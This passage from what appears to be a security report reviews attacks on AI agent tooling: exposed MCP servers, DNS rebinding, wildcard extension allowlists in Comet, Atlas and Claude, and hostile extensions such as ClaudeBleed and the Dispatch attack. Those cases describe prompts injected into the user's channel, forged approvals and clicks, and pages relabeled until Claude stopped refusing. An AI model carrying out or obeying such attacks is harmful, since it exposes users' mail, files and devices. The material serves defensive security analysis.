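The Inspector's proxy also accepted connections from other machines, a common mistake. In June 2025 Backslash Security reported hundreds of MCP servers that listened on all network interfaces, and named the problem NeighborJack. A developer who runs such a server in a café may expose it to everyone on the café's network. Virtualization Review's *MCP Servers Hit by NeighborJack Vulnerability and More* (2025) reports that the company examined more than 7,000 servers. Because the count covers servers rather than the people who run them, it doesn't show how many computers were exposed to others on the same network.

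NeighborJack and the browser flaw are easy to confuse because both involve the address 0.0.0.0. In NeighborJack, the server's author sets the server to *listen on* 0.0.0.0, meaning "all interfaces", and the attacker connects from another machine. In the browser flaw, a web page uses 0.0.0.0 as a *destination* and can reach a server that listens only on localhost. Changing the listening address to localhost fixes NeighborJack but doesn't keep out web pages.

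The MCPJam inspector, a testing tool separate from Anthropic's Inspector, also listened on all interfaces and ran commands without checking who sent them. OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* rates this flaw as more severe than the one in Anthropic's tool, on the grounds that Anthropic's was open to attack only if the user followed a malicious link. Tenable found that older versions of Anthropic's proxy had the same network exposure, which contradicts that comparison.

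### Origin checks and access tokens

Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent open pages in a browser and click on them, had the same weakness before version 0.0.40. It did not check the Origin header, so a website could use DNS rebinding to send it requests and call its tools, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the discovery.

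The Playwright flaw has a CVSS score of 7.2, lower than those of the flaws in Anthropic's two tools. The score is based on only a small loss of confidential data. That estimate is reasonable for an agent's browser with a fresh profile but seems too low for one logged in to the user's mail.

A password or access token protects a local agent only if attackers can't guess it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, required one or the other on its local WebSocket server. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed that any website could still take control of the agent if the user had chosen a weak password. OpenClaw limited the number of wrong guesses, but not for connections from localhost, so a web page open in the user's browser could try hundreds of passwords a second. OpenClaw also asked users to approve new devices, but approved those on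 localhost automatically. Once connected, the attacker could instruct the agent to search private messages, copy files or run commands on the user's devices. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report.

A long random token would have made guessing impractical, but the software must also keep the token secret. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an earlier flaw in which OpenClaw's control page sent the user's stored token to an unverified server address. An attacker who received the token could take over the agent. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

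Each defence stops only some callers:

| Caller | Listening only on localhost | Checking the Origin and Host headers | Requiring a random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website the user visits | No protection | Stops it | Stops it |
| Website that uses DNS rebinding | No protection | Stops it | Stops it |
| Another machine on the network | Stops it | No protection, since the caller can forge both headers | Stops it |
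| Another program on the same computer | No protection | No protection, for the same reason | Stops it only if it can't read the token |
| Script injected into the tool's own page | No protection | No protection | Little protection, since the page can already use the token |

A token gives the widest protection, and both of Anthropic's fixes used one. The header checks are still worth having because they don't depend on a secret. If a website obtains the token, a server that checks the origin will still refuse its requests.

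### The browsers' permission prompt

Browser makers have also begun to restrict access to local services. Google's first attempt, Private Network Access, required local services to opt in before websites could reach them. Van Ieperen reports that this caused compatibility problems. It also couldn't stop a website from communicating with a local app from the same company, because the app could opt in.

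Its successor, Local Network Access, makes the browser ask the user for permission when a public website tries to reach the user's computer or another device on the local network. Chrome 142 introduced the prompt on October 28, 2025, according to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 142* (2025). Van Ieperen found in early 2026 that a request to 0.0.0.0 also triggered the prompt, and judged the permission effective against traditional DNS rebinding.

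At first, the prompt did not cover WebSockets, which Chrome for Developers (2025) had listed as a known limitation during testing. The prompt would have appeared when a website attacked an old copy of the Inspector through ordinary web requests, but not when one attacked an old Claude Code extension through a WebSocket. The OpenClaw flaw became known during this period. Oasis Security found that in early 2026 a website could still open a local WebSocket without any warning in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox. Safari blocked the connection under an older rule against unencrypted connections from encrypted pages.

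Chrome 147 extended the permission to WebSockets on April 7, 2026 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 147*, 2026). The same release extended it to WebTransport, a newer alternative. In the discussion under Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), Hubert Chao of the Chrome team said the team had delayed the WebSocket change several times while consulting developers. Chrome's usage counter had recorded local WebSocket connections at a steady rate of about 0.1%, and Chao thought fraud-detection scripts probably inflated even this figure. The restriction isn't available in Android WebView, the component that many Android apps use to display web pages.

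Google has also split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for the user's own computer. Chao (2026) proposed the split in another notice titled *Intent to Ship*, and *Intent to Extend Experiment* lists it as part of Chrome 145. A user can now let a website find a printer without letting it contact programs on the laptop. Chrome Platform Status, Google's feature tracker, lists an extension of the permission to Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads.

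Firefox followed in the summer of 2026. Mozilla announced the permission in its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), and CyberInsider reports that Firefox 153 turned it on by default for desktop users. Firefox 154 extended it to WebSockets, a change Mozilla had listed in July in its *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026). Safari was further behind. In July, Gower (2026) submitted code for the check to WebKit, Safari's engine, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, but noted that it had no permission prompt yet.

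Even where the prompt works, many users will have trouble answering it. Van Ieperen warns that it is hard for non-technical users to understand, and that people who see too many such prompts may start to approve them all. The permission for the user's own computer isn't limited to one program, so someone who lets a website contact a login helper also lets that website try any agent tool on the same machine.

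Chrome also doesn't apply the check when a website navigates a whole tab or window to a local address. Near the end of the thesis work, van Ieperen learned of a new DNS rebinding attack that used this gap, although it opened a window the user might notice. The prompt doesn't appear when a page on localhost contacts another service on localhost either, so it would not have stopped the script in the Inspector's own page.

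Local Network Access makes attacks from ordinary websites harder, but it restricts only browsers, so it doesn't stop someone else on the same network or a malicious program on the user's computer. The tool's author also can't know which browser a user has or whether the user will click "Allow". The author therefore still has to make the server listen only on localhost, check the headers and require a token, with no exceptions for local callers. If the agent's host can start the server and communicate with it through standard input and output, the author can avoid opening a port.

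## What happens when a web page can command the browser's agent?

A web page that can command a browser's agent can open other websites under the user's logins, read what they show and, in some products, click and type there. Makers of agentic browsers give this power to their own websites on purpose, because the model runs on their servers and the user often talks to it through a web page. The danger is that someone else may get a script to run on one of those websites. In 2025 and early 2026, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic each fixed a product in which a flaw on a minor subdomain gave an attacker a way to use the agent or its tools. (A subdomain is a named part of a company's domain, as forum.openai.com is of openai.com. Each one normally counts as a separate origin.)

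### How a website reaches the agent

Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* describes how Perplexity's browser, Comet, handles a request. The user types it into a chat page on perplexity.ai, and a model on Perplexity's servers chooses an action. For a simple action, such as fetching the text of a page, the chat page sends a message to an extension inside the browser, which carries out the action and returns the result.

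For a longer task, the message makes the extension start an agent. The extension then opens its own connection to Perplexity's servers, receives instructions such as where to click, and carries them out through the debugger API. Comet installs this extension itself, so the user never sees a permission prompt for it and can't remove it from the browser's extensions page.

By default, no web page can send messages to a Chrome extension. Chrome for Developers explains that the extension's author must list the permitted websites under a setting named externally_connectable. An entry can name a single site or use an asterisk as a wildcard to include every subdomain of a domain. Chrome doesn't accept an entry that covers all websites.

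When a page sends a message, the browser's main process compares the page's origin with the list and delivers the message only if they match. The page can't forge its origin, because the browser takes the origin from its own records and not from the message. Firefox doesn't support these messages, according to MDN's *externally_connectable*.

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, uses a different channel. Chromium runs websites in restricted processes that have no direct access to files or browser settings. These processes communicate with the main browser process through a system named Mojo. Microsoft Edge's *Making Mojo Exploits More Difficult* explains that scripts can generally call Mojo only on pages whose code comes with the browser. The settings page, for example, needs this access because, as Chromium's *WebUI Explainer* points out, its job is to manage the browser.

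Ordinary websites don't get access to Mojo because a hostile script could use it to exploit any bug in the main process. Attackers who had taken over a website's process could turn on this access themselves, and Microsoft's team thought this was probably one of their first steps. The team therefore added a protection that crashes the process when an attacker tries this. In Atlas, OpenAI gave its own websites access to Mojo.

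Chromium's developers have a stricter rule for their own pages. The *chrome-untrusted:// FAQ* treats content from the network, including code, as untrustworthy regardless of its source. By that standard, a vendor's website should not have privileged access to the browser, even if the same vendor made the browser, because the site's code arrives over the network.

### Comet's test functions

*Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025), by the security company Hacktron, reported that Comet's agent extension accepted messages from every subdomain of perplexity.ai. Hacktron's researchers therefore needed to run a script on only one of them. They found a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw on a fellowship programme's subdomain, where the logout page redirected visitors to any address given in a link without checking that it was an ordinary web address. A filter in front of the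 site blocked the usual attacks, but the researchers got past it.

The extension treated the fellowship site exactly like the chat page. It also offered functions that Perplexity's developers had apparently written for testing and left in the product. One used the debugger API to take a snapshot of any page the sender named and returned its full contents. It accepted the addresses of files on the user's computer as well as websites.

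Hacktron's team didn't strictly need the test functions, because the real agent's tools could also open a tab and return its text. The team used those tools to read Gmail. They could also start the agent, and in their demonstration they changed the username on a Perplexity account. They failed to run programs on the computer.

Hacktron reported the flaw on August 19, 2025. Perplexity released a patch within a day and paid the researchers $6,000. In its account, Hacktron doesn't say whether the patch narrowed the allowlist, removed the test functions or only repaired the logout page. As late as April 2026, Varonis wrote that a script on any listed website could command the extension.

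Comet checks where a prompt comes from. If a prompt arrives inside a link, the browser turns off the agent's tools so that a malicious link can't make the agent use them. Varonis tested this and found that it worked. But the check applies only to prompts, and a script on a listed website can send a tool request to the extension without one.

### Atlas and the addresses of open tabs

After Comet, two of the same researchers, Pedhapati and sudi, examined Atlas. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* reports that the browser gave every subdomain of chatgpt.com and openai.com access to Mojo. Finding an XSS flaw took longer than it had for Comet, but after a few days the researchers discovered that a page on OpenAI's forum accepted messages from other sites without checking the sender, then opened whatever address a message contained. The page did this only for logged-in visitors, but a second flaw let the researchers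 log a visitor in without the visitor's involvement.

A script on the forum could then call the functions that Atlas had built for its agent. These functions could open, close and switch tabs, search the browsing history, change preferences and list the address of every open tab, but they didn't give the researchers the contents of another site's page. The researchers tried to run scripts on other sites and start a program on the computer, but failed. They also couldn't make the agent leak a victim's email, although they could in Comet.

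Listing web addresses can expose secrets, because addresses sometimes contain them. Many sites use a standard called OAuth to let people log in through another service or link accounts. When a ChatGPT user links a GitHub account, GitHub confirms who the user is and sends the browser back to ChatGPT. The return address contains a temporary code, which ChatGPT exchanges for access to the GitHub account. The same-origin policy normally stops other websites from seeing that address.

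Atlas's list of tabs was always up to date, so a script that requested it repeatedly could catch the code while it was briefly in a tab's address. Pedhapati and sudi demonstrated this with GitHub and gained access to the victim's repositories. They say the technique also works with Reddit and Facebook. Earlier thefts of this kind needed an additional flaw that leaked the address, but Atlas provided it as a normal function.

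Hacktron published the findings on December 2, 2025, and called the vulnerability critical. OpenAI rated it medium, with a CVSS score of 6.0. OpenAI's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), published six months later, mentions access to browsing history and the ability to open or close tabs, but not the login codes. The detailed scoring records a high loss of confidential data in Atlas and none in any other system, which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that reached someone's GitHub repositories. OpenAI also rated the attack as complex, which seems fair because it required two flaws in the forum and a well-timed theft.

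OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas version 1.2025.288.15 and paid a bounty of $5,000. The fix removed openai.com and its subdomains from the allowlist, so the forum lost its access. It left in place a wildcard for chatgpt.com, so a script on any chatgpt.com subdomain could still call the privileged functions.

### The Claude extension and a CAPTCHA

In March 2026, the security company Koi described a flaw it named ShadowPrompt in Anthropic's Claude extension, which adds an agent to Chrome and had more than 3 million users at the time. To run a demonstration for new users, the extension accepted a type of message containing a prompt, which it passed to Claude. Any subdomain of claude.ai could send these messages.

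One of those claude.ai subdomains hosted code from another company, Arkose Labs, which supplied Anthropic's CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Koi found that an outdated version of one CAPTCHA component was still online. It accepted messages from any website without checking the sender, and it displayed the messages' text in a way that let the browser run any scripts in that text.

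An attacker's page could load the old component in an invisible frame and get a script to run there. Because the script had a claude.ai origin, the extension treated its prompt as the user's. The victim only had to visit the page, and saw nothing. Koi's demonstration stole a token that gave lasting access to a Google account's mail, files and contacts.

ShadowPrompt differs from the other two cases because the attacker's instruction still went through the model. Claude could in principle have refused it, though Koi doesn't report how often it did. The usual defences against prompt injection would have been little help, because they try to stop a model from following instructions in web pages and other outside material, and this instruction arrived in the place reserved for the user.

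The repair took two companies about two months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2025 | Koi reports the flaw to Anthropic, which confirms it the next day |
| January 15, 2026 | Anthropic changes the extension to accept messages only from exactly https://claude.ai |
| January 27 | Anthropic closes the report |
| January 29 | Anthropic reopens it, because the CAPTCHA flaw still endangers people with older versions of the extension |
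| February 3 | Koi reports the CAPTCHA flaw to Arkose Labs |
| February 19 | Arkose Labs fixes it |
| February 24 | Koi retests and finds both problems resolved |

The Hacker News reports that version 1.0.41 of the extension was the first with the fix. Anthropic's change was narrower than OpenAI's. The new check stopped the CAPTCHA subdomain from sending prompts and would also block any other subdomain Anthropic set up later.

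### How risk grows with a wildcard

With a wildcard allowlist, the agent is only as safe as the weakest subdomain. Suppose that each of $n$ subdomains has the same probability $p$ of containing an XSS flaw that an attacker could find this year. Suppose also that the flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw on one subdomain makes a flaw on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all the subdomains are free of such flaws is then $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that at least one of them exposes the agent is:

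$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Here is the result for an invented value of 1% for $p$:

| Subdomains on the allowlist | Chance that at least one has a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 39% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 300 | about 95% |

The formula assumes that flaws are independent, but a company's subdomains often share templates and software libraries, so their flaws tend to occur together. For a given $p$, that makes the chance of at least one flaw smaller than the formula gives. If every subdomain ran identical code, the chance would stay at 1% however many there were. The three cases are closer to independence, though, because the flaws were in a fellowship site, a discussion forum and another company's CAPTCHA, which probably shared little code with the chat pages beside them.

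Giving every subdomain the same $p$ is also unrealistic, because a company's security staff probably examine the main chat site much more closely than an old forum. Suppose the main site has a 0.1% chance of a flaw and each of twenty minor subdomains has a 2% chance (these figures are invented too). An allowlist with only the main site then gives the agent a 0.1% chance of exposure. A wildcard raises this to about 33%, and nearly all of that risk comes from sites the agent never needed to accept commands from.

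Companies also lose track of subdomains. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) listed 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular domains, an average of 520 each, and focused mainly on how strangers could take them over. For example, a company may stop using a hosting service but leave a DNS record pointing to it, and a stranger who then opens an account with that service may be able to claim the subdomain. The researchers found exploitable weaknesses in 887 of the domains, or 1.8%, including those of CNN, Cisco and Harvard.

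This figure is old and isn't specific to Perplexity, OpenAI or Anthropic. But it comes from a search centred on takeovers, so it leaves out most XSS flaws of the kind that exposed the three agents. A wildcard allowlist admits attackers who use either takeovers or XSS.

In the laptop example, the agent's message handler had an effort of 3 because the attacker needed a script on one particular website. If a wildcard lets the attacker choose among a hundred websites and the effort falls to 2, the handler's contribution to the attack surface rises from 2 to 3.

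### Were these just ordinary web flaws?

The three XSS flaws were mistakes that programmers have made for decades, and none involved AI. A vendor could reasonably object that the remedy is to fix the websites. An XSS flaw on a company's subdomain could also do harm before browsers had agents. Squarcina and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls one subdomain can attack the company's other subdomains, for instance through shared cookies.

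A flaw on Perplexity's fellowship site gave access to Gmail only because of Comet's extension, and Google had made no mistake that it could correct.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded as if the weakness was in their own products. OpenAI assigned the CVE number to Atlas, not to the forum, and classified the weakness as improper access control. Anthropic fixed its extension five weeks before Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA, and that fix alone stopped the attack for everyone who had the update.

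Another objection is that closing the message channel may gain little if agentic browsers weaken the separation between sites anyway. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which existing agentic browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy, both under attack and during harmless tasks. These violations don't require a flaw in the vendor's website.

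An attacker who relies on prompt injection has to persuade a model, which sometimes fails. In Comet and Atlas, the attacker's script avoided that risk by calling the browser's functions directly, so better training of the model would have made no difference to those attacks. To address the wider problem, Wang and colleagues added a mechanism to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, that enforces the policy on the agent itself. They report that the agent remained useful and ran only slightly slower.

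### What an exact origin leaves open

Anthropic's fix reduces the allowlist to a single website, but anyone who gets a script onto that website can still command the agent. The same risk applies to Microsoft's Copilot sidebar in Edge, which accepts messages only from the exact domain copilot.microsoft.com. The privileged page that receives those messages can use only the functions that Microsoft has connected to it.

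Varonis simulated an XSS flaw in the Copilot website by impersonating the site. This let the researchers read the user's current page every few milliseconds, and they used it to copy the contents of a private GitHub repository. They could also make Edge open another site, although Copilot's chat had told them it couldn't navigate. Microsoft had restricted the chat, but the function behind it still worked for any script with the right origin. The simulation shows what an attacker could do with such a flaw, but not whether Copilot's website has one.

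Brave avoids the problem by loading its assistant's interface from the browser's own files, which is close to what Chromium's rule recommends. According to Varonis, this rules out remote XSS attacks on the interface. Brave presumably has to update the browser to change the interface, whereas an interface hosted on a website can be changed at any time. Brave's assistant also couldn't act on websites when Varonis examined it, so Brave's example doesn't show whether the design would suit a full agent.

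A vendor that keeps its website in control can still limit what the website receives. Chromium's guidance is to send pages that handle outside content only what they need, and to let the user choose in a dialog the browser controls instead of granting the page unrestricted access. If Atlas had given OpenAI's pages only the name of each open site, without the rest of its address, the login codes would have stayed private.

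Vendors seem unlikely to stop letting web pages direct agents on users' computers. Weizman noted in *ThisBash Escape* in November 2026 that Anthropic was retiring one feature that allowed this, but that others, such as Remote Control for Claude Code, still do so by design. An exact-origin check stops other websites from directing such an agent, but it can't distinguish the trusted site's own scripts from one that another browser extension has placed in the page, since both have the same origin.

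## Can other software on the same computer borrow the agent's privileges?

Other software can borrow an agent's privileges if it can get instructions into a channel that the agent's tooling accepts. Researchers have done this with browser extensions that had few rights and with an ordinary Mac program. An extension may already have permission to run scripts on the vendor's website, so these attacks don't require a flaw in the site. They do require the victim to install something, and vendors sometimes respond that an attacker who gets that far has already succeeded.

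### How browsers and operating systems keep software apart

A browser extension gets the permissions its developer declares and the user accepts. Many extensions, such as ad blockers, are allowed to change web pages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that this is normal because the browser gives extensions more privileges than pages. However, the browser runs each extension in its own environment, and one extension may not control another. An extension may control the browser only through the functions the browser offers it, such as those granted by the debugger permission.

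Desktop operating systems traditionally separate users from each other but don't separate the programs one user runs. A program has the rights of the person who starts it and can usually read all of that person's files. In 2018, Apple added a further limit to macOS, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched*, an article on the security researcher's blog wts.dev, explains that each app needs the user's consent before it can use protected resources such as the microphone. macOS stores the user's answers and checks them whenever an app tries to use one of these resources. If an app starts a helper program, macOS usually treats the app as responsible for the helper, so the helper gets the app's permissions.

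If an agent component has broad rights and takes its instructions from a web page, any software that is allowed to change the page can misuse those rights by changing the instructions, which makes the component a "confused deputy".

### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Chrome can show Google's Gemini web app in a tab, where it is an ordinary website, or in a side panel, which the user opens with a button at the top of the window. In the side panel, Chrome let the app read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone so that the assistant could carry out complex tasks.

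A common permission also lets Chrome extensions change network requests and responses. Chrome deliberately allowed extensions to use it to insert code into the Gemini app in a tab, which gave them no special powers. Unit 42 found that the permission also worked on the panel, where the inserted code received all of the panel's abilities. The user only had to open Gemini for Unit 42's test extension to turn on the camera and microphone without asking, read local files and take screenshots of other websites. The extension could also show a fake login page inside the panel, which users have good reason to trust.

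Unit 42 reported the flaw (CVE-2026-0628) on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 in early January 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave it a CVSS severity score of 8.8, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

That article also reports that Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who publicly described the Chrome flaw in March 2026, later applied the same idea to four more products. In each, one trusted web page directs a more powerful component in the browser, and an extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into that page.

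| Product | What the test extension could do | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files and browser profile data, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Read local files, profile data and browsing history, take screenshots, control the agent | $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on July 2, 2026, with a CVSS score of 4.2; $5,000 bounty |
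| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 bounty |

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE numbers and rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties are some evidence that the vendors accepted the findings.

### ClaudeBleed

After the CAPTCHA flaw, Anthropic added an exact-origin check to its Claude extension, but the check doesn't stop a script that another extension places in the claude.ai page. In April 2026 the browser security company LayerX used such a script to command Claude and named the flaw ClaudeBleed. By then people had downloaded the Claude extension more than 7 million times, according to CyberInsider.

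LayerX's test extension listed no special permissions, and LayerX describes it as having no permissions at all. But it did declare a script that would run on claude.ai, and Chrome normally warns users at installation that such an extension can read and change data on the site. That access alone should not let an extension reach anyone's email. Through Claude, however, LayerX's extension sent email, shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied code from a private GitHub repository.

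Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the attacker's script could supply that too. Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's files outside the company, until the researchers changed the labels on the page to make the action look harmless. In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, called this relabeling the most sophisticated part of the attack. A monitor that checks only the prompts would have found an innocent-looking request.

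LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. The May 6 release kept that part and added an approval step instead. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Later in May, Anthropic also stopped other software from writing its own prompts, as The Hacker News (2026) reported after unpacking the July version.

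| Version | What a script from another extension could do |
|---|---|
| 1.0.69 (April 22, 2026) | Give Claude any instruction and confirm it |
| 1.0.70 (May 6) | Give any instruction. The user had to approve sensitive actions in Claude's side panel, but LayerX found a way to start a session without this step |
| 1.0.80 (July 7) | Start any of nine fixed tasks, including ones that read Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar. By default, the user had to approve |

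The approval step in the side panel is a barrier to other extensions because they can't click anything there. There is no approval step if the user has chosen "Act without asking" mode.

The remaining gap was in how the nine tasks start. The extension waited for a click on claude.ai but didn't check whether a person or a script had made it, although browsers mark the difference. Manifold reported this on May 21, and TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports Sharma's view that one more line of code would have fixed it. Manifold also found that the panel's address could switch off the permission checks, but only the Claude extension could create such an address, so attackers could exploit this only if another flaw emerged.

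Anthropic closed both reports. It said that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the first problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the second as information only, because the extension sets that address just for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved before June 9, and the code was unchanged in July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says the patch changed which requests could be made but didn't change who could make them.

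Manifold scored the forged click at 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". The higher score seems too high, because Manifold demonstrated only that a script could start a task. The attacker can no longer choose the instruction, so they may be able to make Claude read someone's mail, but they can't tell it to send that mail to a stranger.

No patch for the forged click had appeared by July 14. In late August Anthropic took the extension out of beta and offered it on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic has completed the fix since.

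### The dispute over Comet's local commands

A hijacked browser agent can usually act only inside the browser, but SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, published in November 2025, reported that Perplexity's Comet browser had an interface that could run programs on the computer. Comet's built-in agent extension, which SquareX calls "Agentic", could use this interface. A second hidden extension, called "Analytics", collected browser data and monitored the Agentic extension.

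In its demonstration, SquareX turned on the browser's developer mode and manually installed a malicious extension. The extension used the Analytics extension's identifier, which gave it that extension's privileges. Moreno and colleagues had earlier criticised Chromium for recognising certain Google extensions by identifier alone. The malicious extension then placed a script in a perplexity.ai page. The script passed a command to the Agentic extension, and the computer ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion.

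Perplexity called this "fake security research" in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, company spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said the report was "entirely false". Perplexity pointed out that a human, not Comet's agent, had turned on developer mode and loaded the malware. The company said the risk, if any, was that someone might trick a person into doing the same.

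SquareX agreed about the developer mode but said it had never claimed that Comet loaded the extension. It had chosen this method to show what the interface allowed without breaking into Perplexity. SquareX thought a real attacker would more likely use an XSS flaw on a Perplexity website or interfere with the victim's network connection. It didn't demonstrate either attack, and Perplexity replied that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards. The XSS route was plausible, though, because Hacktron had found such a flaw three months earlier.

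The two companies also disagree about whether users had to approve commands. Perplexity said that Comet used the interface to run local MCP servers, that users set these up themselves and specify the exact command, and that any further command needs their confirmation. SquareX said that no prompt ever appeared, that the attack worked on every copy of Comet for Windows and macOS without extra configuration, and that three outside researchers had reproduced it. Both accounts could be true if Comet showed prompts on the screens where users normally add a server, but the underlying interface didn't require them. Varonis found a similar gap in Edge's Copilot.

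They also disagree about how SquareX reported the problem. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on November 4 and got no reply. Dwyer says SquareX sent a link to a document that Perplexity couldn't open, and didn't answer when Perplexity asked for access.

After SquareX published on November 19, Perplexity released an unannounced update, and the demonstration then produced only a message that local MCP was not enabled. Perplexity confirmed the change in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* and attributed it to an "abundance of caution", saying the publicity would lead many people to try their own attacks. The update is therefore not an admission that SquareX was right, and SquareX sells a browser security product and gains from alarm about Comet. Still, Perplexity's best argument is about how SquareX got its extension into the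 browser, and it doesn't explain why a message from a web page could start a program at all.

### Atlas and macOS permissions

On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas browser consists of one app that draws the window and another, a version of Chromium, that loads the pages. wts.dev reports that Atlas had a mechanism for starting a different app in place of the supplied Chromium, and that a malicious program could exploit it. macOS then held Atlas responsible for the substitute app and gave the substitute every permission the user had given Atlas. A user who had allowed Atlas to use the microphone would still be exposed after they stopped using the browser. The menu bar would show that the microphone was on, but would name Atlas as the app using it.

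OpenAI decided not to patch this, and its reasons are public only through wts.dev. Chrome's developers exclude attacks by local programs from their threat model, which defines what they commit to defending against. They argue that a program already running on the computer can modify other apps, so the browser can't protect itself. Companies that build on Chromium tend to adopt the same position. If OpenAI accepted reports of local attacks, it would also have to deal with Chromium flaws that Google declines to fix, which would be hard to separate from flaws in Atlas.

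wts.dev replies that Chrome's argument doesn't hold on macOS, where it is now very difficult for one program to insert code into another. The permission system exists precisely so that a program the user has started still has to ask before it records anything. Other developers do defend against such attacks. When the same researcher reported a similar problem in Ghostty, a terminal program, its developers added a prompt.

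The researcher concedes that the bug is arguably not a "hack", that the victim has to download and run something malicious, and that there are legitimate arguments for Chrome's policy. But OpenAI's case looks weak on this bug, because the mechanism was part of the architecture OpenAI designed for Atlas, so the flaw was clearly its own.

### Has an attacker with installed software already won?

Chrome's argument is sound when the attacker's program already has the rights it would borrow. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) shows how an attacker who has already compromised the computer could present Claude Desktop with nonexistent browser tabs and replace its tools' results, which could mislead a user who relies on the agent. But the attacker could steal credentials without the agent, and repairing Claude Desktop's connection to its tools would not remove the attacker. The SpecterOps technique for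 reaching a live Chrome session on Windows also starts from a program with the user's rights.

The argument fails when the user installed something that was meant to have few rights. The test is what the agent's tooling adds to what the software could do alone:

| Attacker's software | What it could do alone | What the agent's tooling added |
|---|---|---|
| Windows program with the user's rights | Read the user's files and start programs | Little |
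| Extension that can change every website | Read and act in the user's web accounts | Through Gemini's panel: local files, camera and microphone. Through Claude's extension: little |
| Extension that can run scripts only on claude.ai | Read and change what the user does on claude.ai | Through Claude's extension: access to mail, documents and code on other sites |
| SquareX's sideloaded extension in Comet | Act inside the browser | Running any program on the computer |
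| Mac program without microphone permission | Run, but not record | The microphone, if the user had allowed Atlas to use it |

ClaudeBleed matters most when a malicious extension has few permissions. An extension that can change every website could read Gmail without Claude's help, and Weizman accepts that a malicious one is already a serious compromise. LayerX argues that an extension with hardly any permissions would probably pass a store's review, and users have less reason to suspect it.

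For SquareX's demonstration, the answer is mixed. The ransomware did far more than an extension is normally allowed to do. However, an attacker who can persuade someone to turn on developer mode and load an extension by hand can perhaps persuade them to run a program directly, without needing Comet. This makes that route into Comet less of a concern, but it doesn't undermine the finding that a web page could start programs.

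Google doesn't seem to apply the objection to extensions. It excludes local attacks from Chrome's threat model, yet it fixed the Gemini flaw and, by Forever Security's figures, paid $7,000 for it. Careful users can still end up with bad extensions. Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send malicious updates to people who had already installed them. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, August 2026) describes a group of Chrome and Edge extensions that turned off security controls and stole login details.

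The objection also does not cover attacks from another computer, which Claude Dispatch makes possible. This feature lets users send tasks from a phone to the Claude Desktop agent. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, so an extension that controlled the website could direct the desktop agent. In the test, Claude at first held off installing an unfamiliar software package, but installed it after a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the web page, where the extension's script could accept them. The package opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to show that it could run code.

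Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14, 2026. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but said it duplicated a flaw found internally. In October, Anthropic said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, the feature's help page still said existing users could keep using it for now, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). Weizman believes the same attack works on Remote Control for Claude Code and on sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, but has not published a test of either.

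Weizman ran the test on one computer, but Dispatch links devices, so the same instructions could in principle travel from a browser at home to a work laptop signed in to the same personal account. The laptop would have no malicious software on it until Claude installed some. Forever Security says it has found personal accounts on its customers' work computers with Dispatch turned on across devices.

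## What have security tests of MCP servers found?

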